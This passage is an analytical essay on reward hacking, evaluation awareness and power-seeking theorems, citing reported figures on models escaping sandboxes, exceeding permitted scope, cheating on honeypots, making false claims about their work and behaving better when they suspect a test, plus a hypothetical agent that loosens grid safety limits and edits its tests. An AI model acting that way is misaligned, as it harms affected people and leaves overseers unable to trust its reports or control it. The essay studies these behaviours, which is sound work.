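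The next generation was worse in some respects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took actions beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it was less likely to leave its sandbox, the isolated environment in which testers run a model. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by the news site Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

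Capability rose over the same period. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes further improvements in coding and reasoning. That announcement also says that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model with different safeguards, so the 73 per cent for Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro and the 39 per cent for Mythos 5 in the sandbox measure the same model in two settings. In both settings the rate fell sharply in later, stronger models.

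Reward hacking hasn't risen steadily with capability. Across successive models it rose steeply for a while and then fell steeply, and in several other comparisons the stronger models hacked less throughout. No one extrapolating from the years before Fable 5 would have predicted the later figures. But two features of the data make the fall hard to interpret.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tested this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a honeypot that invited cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and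 53 per cent with it. peralice describes the work as tentative because it took only a couple of days, and chose this line because it had looked the most revealing in an earlier test.

Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent. At first peralice thought Anthropic might have solved the simpler kinds of reward hacking, and that the remaining cases were mistakes by the graders. A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 made false claims about what its solutions did. It also exploited a weakness in a benchmark task that wasn't a honeypot. It seemed about as bad as Opus 5.5 at lying and exploiting weak graders.

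Anthropic tracks suspicion of this kind by examining a model's internal activity during its safety audits. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested was linked to a specific choice. According to figures collected in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36 per cent, Mythos 5.1 in 35 per cent and Opus 5 in 32 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes as a limitation of its assessment.

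A rough calculation shows how much suspicion would be needed to explain the sandbox figures. Let s be the share of test scenarios in which the model suspects a test:

measured rate = s · (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) · (rate otherwise)

Suppose that Mythos 5.2 never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test, and otherwise leaves as often as Mythos 5, in 39 per cent of scenarios. It would have to suspect a test in about 92 per cent of scenarios (1 − 3.1/39) to bring the measured rate down to 3.1 per cent. Anthropic's figure for suspicion is 43 per cent, but it comes from different tests and counts only suspicion that affected a choice. The UK AI Security Institute, using a looser standard, found that a pre-release version considered the possibility of an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. Considering a possibility is much weaker than acting on it, so suspicion probably explains only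 part of the fall, though we can't tell from these figures how large a part.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested also makes its motives harder to infer. If it cheats less after being told that it is in a test of behaviour, it may want the graders' approval, or it may be taking the statement as a hint about what its user wants. Greater skill at recognising tests makes either response easier, so this gain in capability lowers the measured rate of hacking without showing what the model would do unobserved.

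### Training against known hacks

Developers look for and remove hacks, which changes the reward a model can earn. Luo and colleagues describe how the developers of MiMo-V2.6 use a separate agent to search training tasks for leaked answers, trying both known and new hacks. When DeepSeek found its models looking for answers in unintended places during reinforcement learning, it restricted access to files and networks.

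Once a hack stops earning reward, the optimal policy no longer includes it. A drop in how often a model uses that hack is therefore equally compatible with the model approaching the optimum of its current reward and with it being far from that optimum. The inference predicts more hacking only where hacks still earn reward, and outsiders rarely know which ones do.

Fixing one hack may also leave others open. Luo and colleagues repaired a benchmark task to block the route an earlier model had used to reach the answer, and a replay of the old hack failed. But when they ran models on the repaired task, one of seven attempts found a second copy of the answer by another route. They removed that copy and saw no further access to the answer in a new round of attempts by two models. Although this case concerns a benchmark, developers who test a new model only on the hacks they trained against would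 face the same problem.

A large fall in one well-known type of hack is therefore weaker evidence of a general change than it appears. peralice's results support this, since Fable 5.2 improved greatly on honeypots but not on false claims about its work. Figures from ordinary use are less affected by this problem. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1 says that a class of violations found by its monitoring occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. The violations were aimed at finishing the user's task, with no sign of an independent goal. However, monitoring can count only the violations it detects, and most everyday tasks offer little reason to cheat.

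### Why a hack does not reveal the motive

Even a steady rise in reward hacking wouldn't show that models optimize for reward. Alex Turner argued this in a later essay, after many people had asked whether the behaviour of language models had refuted his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He says "reward hacking" covers two things. In *specification gaming*, an AI finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected answers into its code. In *reward optimization*, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the function that computes it. The 2022 essay was about reward optimization, but Turner says people have observed almost entirely specification gaming.

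Turner's main evidence is an Anthropic experiment from 2024, in which researchers gradually led Claude towards tampering with its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The experiment is old and tested only tampering, so it doesn't cover a model that leaves the reward function alone but chooses its actions for the sake of the score. Turner acknowledges this gap and points out that a model's written reasoning can't fill it. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" might value reward, but it might also be using a loose phrase for doing well, echoing texts about AI, or seeking reward as a means to some other goal.

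Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that a system would form its goals before it learned what reward was, much as children value their friends before they hear about the brain's reward system. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. They may also have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward, and act on it. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone will not turn a model into a reward optimizer.

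He has said he would be proved wrong if a model, given a clear choice between getting more reward and completing the task, chose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks. The preference would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that taught it. The model would also have to act on the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

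The last condition is demanding. A model that simply does whatever it believes its graders reward, as the late version of o3 studied by Højmark and colleagues did, wouldn't meet it. If Turner's prediction holds, this milder kind of reward-seeking could still be widespread.

Tests of successive models could separate these possibilities better than hacking rates do. Testers could repeat Højmark and colleagues' o3 experiment on each new model, varying what the model believes about its graders and measuring how much its behaviour changes in response. If that change grew with each generation, it would support the inference more strongly than any rise in hacking, provided the models couldn't tell the tests from real work.

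Testers could also give each model a chance to use a kind of hack unlike any that its developers had rewarded or trained against, on tasks where its honest attempts fail. A general interest in reward should carry over to the new hack, but a narrow habit learned in training should rarely do so. Because a model might use the hack just to finish the job for its user, the test would need to include some cases where the hack raises the score but gives the user nothing useful.

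## Deciding when reasoning from the optimum is sound

Testers can compare only existing models. Anyone judging a future system, or a training method untried at scale, has to reason in advance, and the optimal policy is often the only one whose behaviour they can work out. Writers reason from that policy for three purposes, which need different amounts of support.

| Purpose | Example | What the reasoning needs |
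|---|---|---|
| Predicting what a system will do | "It will take over its own reward signal" | Evidence that the trained policy shares this behaviour with the optimal one |
| Ruling out what a system will do | "It won't let a beginner beat it" | The system can see a better option and has a motive to take it |
| Stress-testing a training scheme | "If training worked perfectly, would the result be safe?" | An account of what the reward favours |

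### The cheat sheet and the chess champion

Alex Turner spent thousands of hours proving theorems about optimal policies. Richard Ngo told him online that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Ngo asked what the optimal policy for humans would be, meaning the arrangement of neurons that maximizes reproductive fitness. Under that policy, people would probably be born knowing arbitrarily large amounts of information, which doesn't help predict what real people do.

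Turner replied that developers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimum, so researchers should know what happens there. If a training scheme is unsafe at the optimum, anyone who claims it is safe in practice needs a strong explanation of why. He added that optimal behaviour is easier to analyse than nearly optimal behaviour, so he starts with the optimal case and then adds the differences that matter, as a physicist might first model a cow as a sphere.

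Ngo answered that almost none of the convergence theorems cover the neural networks people use, and that the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex and needs infinite computation. In his view, an optimal lookup table is "a cheat sheet" that has nothing to do with skill, though it happens to look like skill in very simple cases. He added that he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in the video game StarCraft, but could still say confidently that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

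The poker program Cepheus is a near-optimal lookup table that can only play poker, which supports Ngo's point about the cheat sheet. But Turner had a better argument for a narrower use of the optimum. He didn't know how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was sure that Kasparov wouldn't let him force checkmate in two moves. Similarly, if someone claims that a superintelligent system would follow some plan, a critic can refute the claim by describing a plan that serves the system's goal better, because the system can think of any plan that people can.

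This reasoning works for Kasparov because he has seen short mating threats thousands of times. It would have failed for KataGo, which missed the ring attack even though people can see the danger. The reasoning therefore works only if the system itself can recognize the better option, and people's ability to see that option is only partial evidence that the system can.

Turner gave examples of bad and good reasoning from the optimum. Suppose the laws of physics would make an agent godlike if it performed some convoluted series of actions. Performing them would be optimal for almost any goal, but it would be silly to predict that a real agent will do it, because even a smart agent isn't omniscient. It is more reasonable to predict that a smart agent will avoid shutdown, because most goals go better if the agent keeps running, and an agent can notice this without being optimal.

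Ngo's last objection was that the goals networks learn may be distributed very differently from the reward functions a mathematician can write down. If training were good at producing rule-followers and bad at producing planners, agents could do well on almost any reward without developing a drive to survive. Turner agreed that this was important but still doubted that the idealized theory made anyone's reasoning worse.

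Turner later added a note to the exchange, writing that Ngo had been "very right" and that ignoring him had been a serious error that made Turner's work much less impactful. He still thinks the theorems are interesting, but as statements about goals that a planning system represents internally, not about optimal policies for a reward function.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

These theorems try to formalize *instrumental convergence*, the old idea that intermediate aims such as staying switched on or gathering resources are useful for many different final goals. Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli published the best-known version in 2021 as *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. The philosopher David Thorstad sets out their model and criticizes it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026).

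The model has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and an agent that moves between them. The power of a state s is roughly how much an optimal agent could collect from there on, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the return of the best policy starting from s. R(s) is the reward at s, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

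Turner and his co-authors proved that states with more options have at least as much power under most reward functions. They also proved a similar result for actions. Suppose one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything another action leads to, and the agent can't reach either region any other way. Then, of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many make the first action more likely to be optimal than the second as make it less likely.

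An example from their paper shows how the counting works. An agent in a corridor can shut itself down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It can't leave a room once inside. Each room has two places. In the right-hand room the agent can stay in either place or move between them. In the left-hand room it can stay in only one place, and if it goes to the other it must return immediately.

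There are 120 ways to assign the rewards 1 to 5 to the five lasting states (shutdown and the two places in each room). For an agent so patient that only its long-run average reward matters, going right is best in 56 of them and going left in 30. Shutting down is best in 28, less than a quarter, and the other six are ties. Turner and his co-authors concluded that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, and conjectured that they also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

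### Theorems that do without the optimum

The count doesn't require an optimal agent, because it is the same for an agent that always picks the plan with the lowest average reward. Replacing each reward r with 6 − r turns the worst plan into the best one, and this replacement only rearranges the 120 orders. Both agents therefore go right in 56 orders, go left in 30 and shut down in 28.

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), generalized the result in this direction. Because a trained agent need not be even approximately optimal for its reward, they examined models of decision-making that range from optimal to random. The property that matters, which the confused agent has, is being *retargetable*, meaning that someone can redirect the system's choices by changing a setting, such as which outcomes carry the high rewards.

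Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the work to trained agents in 2023. They assumed that an agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training, and argued that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This removes the assumption that the agent pursues the training reward itself.

These repairs answer the objection that real systems aren't optimal. But if an agent that always does its worst shows the same tendency as one that always does its best, the tendency comes from counting every assignment of rewards equally, not from skill. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect more capable systems to avoid shutdown more often, and their relevance depends on whether training selects goals roughly as shuffling rewards would.

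### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad objects to counting shuffled versions of an agent's values, because the agent maximizes only the values it has. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a person who likes robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more shuffles that favour crime. This doesn't show that a decent person was lucky to turn out decent. A system that learns its values from reasonably good training data may likewise have been unlikely to end up with most of the shuffled versions.

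He also shows that the conclusion depends on how the states are modelled. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers would then have an easy fix, and the danger wouldn't last. A defender could reply that any sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states are much the same, but by that reasoning the number of states shouldn't have mattered for shutdown either.

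Thorstad also objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. The argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity needs agents that would sacrifice everything else for power, and a result about keeping options open doesn't show that agents would do this. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

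An earlier version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), adds what Thorstad calls the "wise fool" problem. The arguments describe agents wise enough to overpower humanity, then model them with reinforcement learning too simple to capture even human thinking. Ngo had made much the same complaint about cheat sheets. Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, and so can't show what those people are likely to build.

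Turner now agrees with the main point. In his 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he describes himself as "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cites both of his papers as examples. He borrows a comparison from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Among the functions that fit a network's training data, far more fail on everything else than generalize. Someone who counted functions would therefore expect networks to memorize and never generalize, yet networks trained on a sample of addition problems learn to add.

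Thorstad is less convincing about what language models would do. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. He takes this as a sign that models understand human aims too well to pursue a badly specified goal at any cost. But a model can understand that an action is unwanted and still take it, as Fable 5's deliberate hacks on software benchmarks suggest.

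A simpler argument about shutdown doesn't rely on the counting. A system trying to finish a project can't finish it while switched off, and it needs only ordinary competence to recognize this. But the argument applies only to systems that care more about finishing the project than about obeying an instruction to stop. Theorems about optimal policies can't establish whether training produces such systems, because that is a question about motives.

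### Can falling short make a bad scheme safe?

Turner's first reply to Ngo used the optimum as a stress test. A critic of Turner's 2024 essay made the same point more forcefully, arguing that if an AI would be misaligned even under the best assumptions about how well training converges, breaking those assumptions is very unlikely to make it aligned while leaving it highly capable.

Another participant thought this went too far and offered wireheading as an exception. A system might never hack its memory by chance, and might avoid doing so even after it understood how, as people avoid addictive drugs. Training would then never reward the hack. The critic answered that this only replaces one failure with another that is equally bad or worse.

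The two were arguing about different targets. The critic is right that errors in training won't steer a system toward exactly what its designers want if that is a small target and the system starts far from it. But wireheading is also a small target, and errors can easily make a system miss it. The rocket comparison also assumes that training does all the steering. A language model begins reinforcement learning after pretraining on human text, and may already behave roughly as its developers want. In that case, stopping well short of the reward optimum could preserve that behavior, as with the craftsman.

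When a scheme fails at the optimum, it therefore matters whether the failure requires the exact optimum or only a competent policy. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner described an experiment in which an agent earned reward for reaching a goal. It could shove a box irreversibly into a corner or take a slightly longer path around it. This failure doesn't require an optimal policy, since any agent that learns to take the shorter path will shove the box. Turner's method penalizes the agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other, randomly chosen goals.

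A scheme that passes the stress test can still fail in practice. The mouse that learned to go to the corner was trained on a reward whose optimal policy goes to the cheese. So failure at the optimum is a warning that a designer should investigate, but success there doesn't show that the trained system will be safe.

### Cohen's "sufficiently advanced" agent

Some arguments about the optimum apply only to extremely capable systems. Michael Cohen made one in a 2022 essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. It defends an earlier paper in which he derived, from six assumptions, that a sufficiently advanced agent planning over the long term in an unknown environment would kill everyone. Even after adding up optimistic estimates for each way of avoiding this, Cohen put the chance of catastrophe at 39 per cent or more. He later wrote with Hutter that imitators are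 probably safe.

Unlike many writers, Cohen defines "sufficiently advanced" AI, as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to. He doesn't expect merely human-level AI to pose this risk directly. But this definition only sets a threshold of ability. To show that such a system would also try to get reward, he needs a different premise, that the system earns reward extremely well across a wide variety of settings. He argues that nothing can do that without trying to.

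A program that wants to win at chess, and has no interest in reward, can earn reward for chess at a superhuman level, but he concedes that some settings are exceptions. His main example is an agent that keeps meeting unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to notice what produces reward in each new game and then do more of it, which he calls deliberately optimizing reward. Once the agent has found that this strategy works in games, it should at least consider it elsewhere, and will discover that it works there too.

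The first half of this is sound. The network that switched levers after a few failures is a small example of the same skill. The second half depends on how much the strategy earns on other tasks. On the 980 coding tasks with sound tests, thinking about reward earns no more than writing correct code, so there is no reason to expect training on them to spread the habit. It does earn more on the 20 tasks with faulty tests. The late version of o3, whose honesty changed with its beliefs about grading, suggests that real training can include enough faulty tasks for the habit to spread.

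Cohen's argument therefore needs a policy whose return is close to the maximum over a very broad range of tasks, including tasks where maximizing reward differs from achieving the obvious goal. A system that became able to take over the world mostly through pretraining could meet his definition but not this condition. Cohen considers that imperfect training might leave an agent with a poor policy, but he says he expects such failures to become rarer as agents advance, which is how he gets from capable to optimal.

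Turner's favourite comparison is with people, who don't spend their lives chasing the brain's reward signal. Cohen thinks this is weak evidence about AI because people aren't pure reinforcement learners. They have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, and he suspects that other instincts cancel the urge to exploit easy pleasures. This is a fair objection to the human analogy, but it also weakens his own case about language models, which aren't pure reinforcement learners either. Any character a model brings from pretraining might restrain it in a similar way.

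### A flawed objective and a perfect agent

The catastrophe theorem by Marklund and colleagues assumes that the agent maximizes its objective exactly, which is the strongest possible assumption about closeness to the optimum. The paper calls that objective a *proxy reward* because it only approximates what the designer wants.

Catastrophe has a precise meaning in the paper. One reference point is the best result available from a policy that someone chooses without any information, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other is the result of perfectly pursuing an arbitrary goal, which Marklund and colleagues expect to be far worse because a superintelligent agent would rearrange the world to suit it. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. If the rewards of different outcomes are independent, a proxy that avoids catastrophe must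 carry at least this much information about the designer's wishes:

bits needed ≥ (1 / p) · KL(t ‖ ε)

Here t is the safety threshold and ε is a number slightly above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. KL compares two coins that land heads with probabilities t and ε. Finally, p is the average chance, across environments, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, for the outcome where that average is highest.

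The size of the bound depends on these numbers. If t is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the KL term is about 4 bits, and the designer needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Any developer could supply that. Marklund and colleagues have far more extreme values in mind. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of safe outcomes in case the first ones are unattainable. They also prove a version that lets the agent generalize across similar outcomes, but argue that this generalization may not help much.

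Their result about limited agents says more about real systems. Instead of maximizing proxy reward outright, a limited agent chooses a probability P for each policy so as to maximize

λ · (average proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ is the starting distribution, which contains no information about the environment, and λ is what the paper calls optimization pressure. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy and some positive λ give a better result than any uninformed policy, however few bits the designer supplies. This is a counterexample to the rocket argument, because the same kind of scheme can be useful before it reaches the optimum even when it is catastrophic at the optimum. But the proof does not give developers a way to find a good λ.

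A little algebra shows how close to the optimum the danger begins. The solution to the limited agent's problem gives each policy a probability proportional to P₀(π) · e^(λ · score). Suppose harmful policies have a starting share p₀ and score Δ more on the proxy than the rest. Then

odds of a harmful policy = p₀ / (1 − p₀) · e^(λΔ)

The table shows how much pressure it takes before the agent picks a harmful policy half the time.

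| Starting share of harmful policies | Advantage of 0.5 | Advantage of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | λ ≈ 28 | λ ≈ 691 |
| One in a hundred | λ ≈ 9 | λ ≈ 230 |

With an advantage of 0.5, the agent at this point is still 0.25 short of the best possible score, so the danger can arise before the agent reaches the exact optimum. Differences in knowledge don't explain the danger either, because the limited agent knows its environment as well as the perfect one does. The paper describes a lower λ as constraining "capabilities", but in the formula λ limits how far reward can move the agent from its starting behaviour. A system could know a great deal and still have a low λ, which is roughly the position of a language model with a lot of pretraining and little reinforcement learning.

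Marklund and colleagues distinguish their agent from actual products. They note that developers often stop reinforcement learning early and then deploy a system with frozen parameters, which isn't explicitly optimizing an objective of this kind. They leave to future work whether such a system might behave as if it were.

### Large, findable and reinforced

The formula for the limited agent suggests that a conclusion about the optimum also holds for a system that falls short of it if the option that makes the optimum dangerous is large, findable and reinforced.

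An option is large if it earns much more reward than the alternatives on tasks that come up often, which is Δ in the formula. It is findable if the system can think of it or find it by chance without unlimited search. It is reinforced if training rewarded it, or something close enough for the tendency to carry over. Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another, as the table of pressures shows, but the argument fails if any condition is missing entirely.

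| Predicted behaviour | Large? | Findable? | Reinforced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot shoves the box to take the shorter path | Slightly, but on every attempt | Yes | Yes |
| A coding model exploits weak tests | Yes, when its honest attempts fail | Yes, and models have done so | Yes, until developers block the exploit |
| An agent that runs a power grid relaxes safety limits to reduce outages | Yes, if its reward counts outages | Yes, for a competent programmer | Only if training included similar shortcuts |
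| A system takes control of its own reward signal | Yes | Yes, for a system that knows how developers trained it | Not unless it happened in training |

Marklund and colleagues give an example of a catastrophe involving the power grid. Their imagined agent loosens the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests. The agent doesn't have to be perfect to do this, since a good programmer could take either step. The example doesn't explain why a trained system would take those steps if nothing like them had earned reward before.

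Arguments about future AI most often fall short because training would not reinforce the behaviour they predict, which is too dangerous for developers to allow. Such an argument can still be right, but it then depends on how motives generalize. For example, it may require evidence that a model rewarded for exploiting tests would also want to seize its reward signal, and the optimal policy provides no evidence about that.
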